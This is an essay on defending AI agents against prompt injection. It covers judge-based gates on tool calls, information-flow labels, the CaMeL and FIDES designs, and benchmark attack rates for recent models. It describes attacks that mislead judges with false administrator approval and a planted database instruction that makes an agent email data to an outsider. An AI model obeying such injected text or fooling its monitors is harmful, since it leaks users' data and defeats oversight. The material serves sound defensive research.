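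More information can improve the trade-off if the judge can use it. Ray made 123 pairs of identical tool calls that differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. A judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised call the higher score in 96.7% of pairs, counting ties as half. A judge with 3 billion parameters did so in 56.1%, and one with half a billion in 50%, the same as guessing.

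Misses accumulate over a long task. If the agent attempts a violation at each of H steps, and the judge misses each one independently with probability β, then the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − β)ᴴ

If a judge misses 5% of violations and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempted violations gets past it is 64%. An agent that rarely attempts a violation is much safer behind the same judge, but an attacker will try to make it attempt many.

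Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short task descriptions from AgentDojo, 35 of which were attacks, and used a statistical method to set each judge's threshold to keep the rate of missed attacks below a chosen limit. At a 5% limit, the resulting thresholds blocked everything for every judge. The small sample is enough to explain this, because with only 17 or 18 attacks to set the threshold, the method can't certify a 5% miss rate however good the judge is. At a 10% limit, the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks.

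These guarantees also assume that future violations resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and an attacker can make sure they don't. When Ray added a short false claim of an administrator's approval to the text the judge read, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges.

Ray then ran an agent on AgentDojo 949 times under each of three conditions.

| Gate | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
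|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | None | 25.4% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 3.2% | 12% | 24.3% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 0.4% | 78% | 18.0% |

The smaller judge stopped more attacks because its gate was far stricter, not because it was better at recognising them. The reduction with the larger judge could be due to chance.

Blocking an action can change what the agent does next. In 389 paired runs with and without the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and five succeeded only with it. For the more lenient gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Random variation between runs might account for some of the attacks that succeeded only with a gate, but an agent may also respond to a refusal by trying another harmful action. Developers therefore can't learn how well a gate works from recordings of an agent that ran without one.

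### Where the argument from program security fails

Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can determine in advance, for every agent that can run any program with unlimited time and memory, whether the agent will obey Alice's rule if left to itself. This conclusion does not apply to an agent that runs behind a gate.

Suppose every outside action of a program p must pass through a gate M that enforces a particular rule, and call the combined system M[p]. Rice's theorem applies only when some of the systems being considered obey the rule and others break it. But M[p] obeys the rule for every p, including the Goldbach program and the programs written to defeat a certifier, so the theorem does not apply. A procedure that always answers "yes" correctly decides whether M[p] obeys the rule. *The Ineliminable Anchor* acknowledges that controlling a system's later behaviour is a different problem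 from certifying it.

The third step of the argument fails because it treats the whole system as an arbitrary program, when only p is arbitrary. The developer chooses the program M and has to verify only M and the claim that no action can bypass it. Anderson's 1972 report set out the same requirements for a reference monitor.

The gate for Alice's rule is harder to build than the one for P2. The gate can block any message that contains the digits of her account number, but an agent could spell them out in words or spread them over several messages. To catch every version, the gate needs either a judge, which can make mistakes, or a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending after a file read, which also blocks the reply to Dana. A gate cannot enforce a duty such as eventually answering Dana, and no procedure can certify in advance that every agent will fulfil it.

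The gate also has to check the right actions. A request to run a script is a single tool call whose argument is a whole program. Deciding from the script's text whether it will ever leak the number means certifying an arbitrary program, so Rice's theorem applies again. If the gate instead checks each message and web request that the script tries to send, it can treat the script as another p.

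## How securing an agent compares with securing a program

Operating systems can restrict what a program does even if nobody has certified it, and a gate in front of an agent's tools can do much the same for the agent. But the gate's designer has less to work with than the engineers who secured ordinary programs, because a reviewer has no finished code to read and the agent takes new instructions while it works. The designer also has some freedoms that those engineers lacked.

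### What makes agents harder to secure

A reviewer can read a phone app's code to see whether the app needs the permissions it requests. Alice's assistant has no such code, and the only specification is her sentence about the hall. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a language model as all possible programs at once, because the same model can compute many different functions.

The model is also hard to rely on for security. Engineers try to keep the trusted computing base, the parts of a system on which its security depends, small and predictable. Modern processors, for example, can mark a region of memory so that nothing stored there runs as code, and other defences can build on this rule because it always holds. A model trained never to reveal account numbers may still reveal them, with a probability that depends on the rest of the prompt.

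A processor has a fixed set of separate instructions, whereas a model turns text into continuous numerical values. Attackers can use optimisation methods to search for harmless-looking input that changes the model's behaviour. Researchers can prove that some neural networks give the same answer when noise slightly alters the input. A comparable proof for an agent would have to cover tools that other people run and the combined effect of the tools' results over many steps.

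Facts from outside the model can correct some of its mistakes. SkillFence, a defence for voice assistants, uses a person's browsing history and installed apps to correct the assistant's misunderstandings. Alice's address book could similarly help her assistant decide which Dana she meant, provided the assistant can't edit it.

### What makes them easier

Alice's assistant can affect the outside world only by calling one of its four tools. A program on her laptop can make hundreds of kinds of request to the operating system, and many of them, such as a request to write some bytes to a file, reveal little about the program's purpose. A request to send a particular text to Dana reveals much more. The assistant's security advantage shrinks if it gets a browser or a command shell.

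Agents also cope better with denied requests. An ordinary program may crash if the system denies a request its author expected to succeed. An agent can read the reason for the denial and look for another way to finish the task, though it may choose a worse one.

The designer of an agent can also make it easier to secure by limiting what it does. A payroll program has to run the payroll, but the maker of an assistant can decide that it will never carry out a to-do list it finds in an email, and build it so that it can't. Users lose that feature, but the security problem becomes smaller.

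### Code that arrives at run time

Some conventional software closely resembles an agent that picks up new instructions as it works. Web pages load scripts from other companies while the user is reading, and many programs accept plugins, so the original developer can't inspect everything that will eventually run.

Browser makers solved this by confining scripts according to their origin, rather than having the browser decide whether a script was good. An origin is the combination of protocol, domain and port from which a page came. A script that belongs to one origin generally can't read data that belongs to another, so a malicious script can still run, but it can't read Alice's bank statement in another tab. Site owners can also list where scripts may load from, put another company's content in a restricted frame, and record a fingerprint of an approved script so that the browser rejects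 an altered version.

Agents load instructions from tool descriptions, add-on skills and web pages, much as programs load scripts. But Christodorescu and colleagues note that the source of an instruction is hard to establish, whereas a script usually loads from an explicit address over a secure connection. They also note that nothing reliably limits what an instruction can affect once the model has read it.

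A web page also has an owner who decides which scripts to include. If the owner includes another company's script directly, without a frame, the script gets the same access to data as the page. Text in an agent's prompt is in much the same position, but Alice never decided to include the hall's website in her errand, and its text is still in the prompt with her account number.

### What could serve as an instruction's origin

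The obvious candidate is the author. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system from Microsoft that can label each piece of data with the set of people who could have written it. If W(x) is that set for x, then data derived from both x and y has the label

W(x) ∪ W(y)

The label on Alice's request lists only her. Once the prompt also contains Dana's email and the hall's page, anything the model writes could have come from any of the three. After enough steps, nearly every label lists every source, and the monitor can no longer use labels to tell tool calls apart. Browsers avoid this problem because they can run scripts from different origins separately, while a model reads all its text together.

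A closer counterpart to origin would combine the author with the choices Alice has left to that author. Let D(w) be the choices that she has left to writer w. The monitor would accept a value v for choice c only if

c ∈ D(w) for every w in W(v)

The hall's page could then supply the capacity given in the reply, but not the reply's recipient. Nobody has written down D, and an attacker who takes over Dana's account can make any choice Alice left to Dana.

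The rule works less well for the £499 caterer. The assistant chose after reading several caterers' websites, so the choice is labelled with all their names, and Alice didn't leave the choice to any of them. The monitor would block the booking, but it would also block one based on an honest comparison of menus and prices.

Fingerprints are useful for text that people can review in advance. A company could approve the exact description of a tool and reject any later version until someone has checked it. Fingerprints don't help with Dana's email, which nobody can review before it arrives.

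### The case that agents are at least as open-ended as programs

Agents that write and run code raise every problem that programs do, including the undecidable ones. They also have a component whose behavior nobody can fully predict, and their specification is incomplete. On this view, the theory of program security is only a starting point, because it assumes that engineers know what the program is supposed to do.

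Even if instructions were completely separated from data, some attacks would still work. Memory protection stops attackers from running code they have stored as data, so they learned to chain together pieces of code already in the program. Similarly, a tool's description might include an example call containing an attacker's address, which an agent could copy without obeying any command. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a model can't act on data unless the data influences what it does.

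A proof of security has to start from assumptions. Much of cryptography assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, and system security assumes that attackers cannot tamper with the trusted computing base. It is unclear what the corresponding assumption would be for an AI agent.

This argument is convincing about specification but less so about enforcement. A gate can limit payments to £200 per recipient per day however unpredictable the agent is, and the gate's designer doesn't need to understand how the model works. The open-ended part is deciding which limits Alice's sentence implies and whether the harm involves something a gate can check.

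This view would be weakened if a general-purpose agent could do nearly all its ordinary work under a policy its designers fixed beforehand, while independent attackers failed to make it exceed its authority. A reliable way to find which text caused a tool call would also weaken it. The view would be strengthened if serious incidents keep occurring in which every call complied with a sensible policy.

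### The case for restricted designs

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current kinds of language model. They therefore ask which useful agents people can already build securely.

"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" describes six designs that follow, to different degrees, the strict rule that Willison quotes. Under this rule, untrusted input can't trigger a consequential action, meaning one that harms the system or its surroundings. The agent's output must not create a danger later either, for example through a link that carries private data.

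| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading untrusted content | Change what a planned message says |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns, say, yes or no | Get a document misclassified |
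| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another without tools reads untrusted text | Corrupt a value the planner uses but cannot read |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a whole program before the software reads the data | Corrupt values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the action chosen before the removal |

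The last pattern defends against users who are attackers, such as a customer who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The others mostly protect the user from outsiders, but several of them don't stop an outsider from tampering with the content of a message. If Alice asks an assistant to send her schedule to her boss, an injection in her calendar can't add a recipient, but it can change the schedule that the assistant sends.

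### How CaMeL and FIDES separate planning from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is an example of the code-then-execute pattern. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a Python program.
2. An interpreter runs the program and keeps the tools' results in variables that the planning model never reads.
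3. If a step requires understanding untrusted text, the program passes the text to a second model, which has no tools.
4. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks a security policy before each tool call.

Untrusted data can determine which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a branch. The second model acts like a browser frame, because the untrusted text it reads can mislead it but can't reach the tools.

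FIDES keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the planner chooses a tool call after each result. If a result has a more restrictive label than the planner's prompt, the software stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can ask a separate model about the contents and limit the answer to yes or no, or to an item from a list. An attacker who controls k yes-or-no answers can produce at most 2ᵏ combinations, and so has far less influence than free text would allow.

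Alice's errand could fit this design. A separate model would read Dana's email and mark which of four facts she wants: the deposit, the capacity, the date or the start time. The planner would take the deposit from the booking file, the capacity from the hall's page as a number, and Dana's address from Alice's contacts. Even an attacker who wrote the email could only select one of 2⁴ = 16 combinations of these facts, none of which includes the account number. But the designer would have to allow the agent to send Dana those four facts, and the agent couldn't answer a question about parking.

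FIDES guarantees that the agent doesn't copy secret data directly into a call that an outsider can observe, but an outsider could still infer something about that data from which calls the agent makes. Costa and colleagues chose this property over noninterference, which is stricter.

### What the restrictions cost

In the original tests with GPT-4o, FIDES blocked every attack that would have broken its policies. It completed 41% to 59% of ordinary tasks across AgentDojo's four settings, compared with 70% to 99% for the same model without protection. These figures are now dated. With o1, a stronger model of the time, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, up from 41% with GPT-4o.

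Costa and colleagues classified the tasks by whether the agent must choose its next action based on what it has just read. Only 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks require this, compared with about 43% of the messaging tasks and 44% of the banking tasks. How much a restricted design limits an agent therefore depends heavily on the job.

Peters-Gill and colleagues give more recent figures for CaMeL. They tested systems in which one agent hands work to others, both with CaMeL on each agent and with an extended version called multi-CaMeL. The tests used AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, and MultiAgentDojo, which divides AgentDojo's tools among several agents. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks the systems completed when they were not under attack.

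| Tests and model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssetOpsBench, Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| AssetOpsBench, GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| MultiAgentDojo, Claude Fable 5, without refusals | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| MultiAgentDojo, GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| MultiAgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |

The newer models lost much less than GPT-4.1 on MultiAgentDojo, which supports the hope that better planners will reduce this loss. But Fable 5 lost about 20 percentage points on AssetOpsBench, more than GPT-4.1 lost there with CaMeL on each agent. Most failures occurred because the agent discovered that it needed another step only after its program could no longer be changed. In other cases, a second agent returned data for the wrong machine or dates, and the program continued anyway.

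These tests also used no security policies beyond the fixed plan. A policy restricting where data could go would probably have blocked some more tasks.

Multi-CaMeL exists because protecting each agent separately is not enough. In one experiment, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent included the summary in its English request to a messaging agent, whose planner treated the whole request as trusted and added the email to its plan. Each agent followed its own plan, but the label on the data was lost when the data passed between them.

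Multi-CaMeL sends the instruction and the data separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On MultiAgentDojo, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. The guarantee still depends on the interpreter, which inherits a fault from CaMeL: it can treat a value as trusted even though an untrusted condition determined it.

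Security restrictions don't ensure that an agent makes sensible decisions. In one FIDES test, the user asked the agent to change a bank password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent changed the password because one payment was large, without reading what any payment was for. No policy blocked the change, because the agent had used only trusted data.

The case for restricted designs would be much stronger if newer models completed almost as many tasks with CaMeL as without it, including tasks where the plan depends on what the agent reads. If CaMeL continues to lower the best models' task completion by nearly 20 points, many users will turn it off. Attacks that do serious damage within a permitted plan would also weaken the case, since the restrictions are not designed to prevent them.

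### The case for better judgement

A model with good judgement could protect Alice without a list of permitted facts or a plan fixed in advance. It could answer Dana's question about parking and leave out the account number. It might also notice that renewing a subscription means entering a new contract, which a check on the amount would not reveal. And it could avoid mistakes that involve no attacker, which defences against injection often ignore.

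The best evidence for this view in the CaMeL study comes from GPT-5.5. None of the 949 attacks on it succeeded even without CaMeL, whose restrictions reduced its task completion rate on MultiAgentDojo by 13 to 21 percentage points without measurably improving security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this result may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark, and that adaptive attackers had some success against every leading model in large-scale tests.

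Developers now publish injection results in system cards, the reports on their tests of a new model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for a model from late 2025 on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. One strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and a hundred attempts 63%. If the attempts had been independent, a hundred would have succeeded

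1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

of the time. Some targets evidently resisted attack after attack while others gave way quickly, so an average rate says little about any one deployment.

An agent's security also depends on its interface. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance that at least one of 200 attacks would succeed was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

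Claude Opus 5 did much better. According to The Decoder, no attack on its browser agents succeeded in 129 test scenarios. On a general Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, and attackers don't choose scenarios at random.

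OpenAI's tests produced similarly low rates. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions. Attacks hidden in material from tools, the kind that threaten Alice, succeeded 3.77% of the time. Both rates are for attempts in OpenAI's test environments and don't estimate how often real deployments fail.

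Both companies have released newer models since. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) came out on November 9, and OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model break its developer's rules, so better resistance to jailbreaks doesn't automatically mean better resistance to instructions hidden in an email.

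Dongol counters these results with work by Nasr and colleagues, in which attackers who adapted their methods bypassed twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A low success rate for fixed attacks may therefore last only until someone has a reason to look for better ones. An attacker can also send the same email to thousands of assistants and needs only a few of them to fail.

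Better judgement may well prevent most everyday failures, especially those without an attacker. It is a weaker basis for letting an assistant hold secrets, read strangers' mail and send messages unsupervised, because one failure there can be irreversible. Supporters of this approach could strengthen their case by publishing how often attacks succeed after hundreds of attempts, on every interface, by outsiders who know the defence and are paid for breaking it. If those rates stayed at zero for a year or more, it would be hard to justify a restricted design that can't complete a fifth of Alice's tasks. A single attack that took little effort and worked on several leading models would be strong evidence against relying on judgement.
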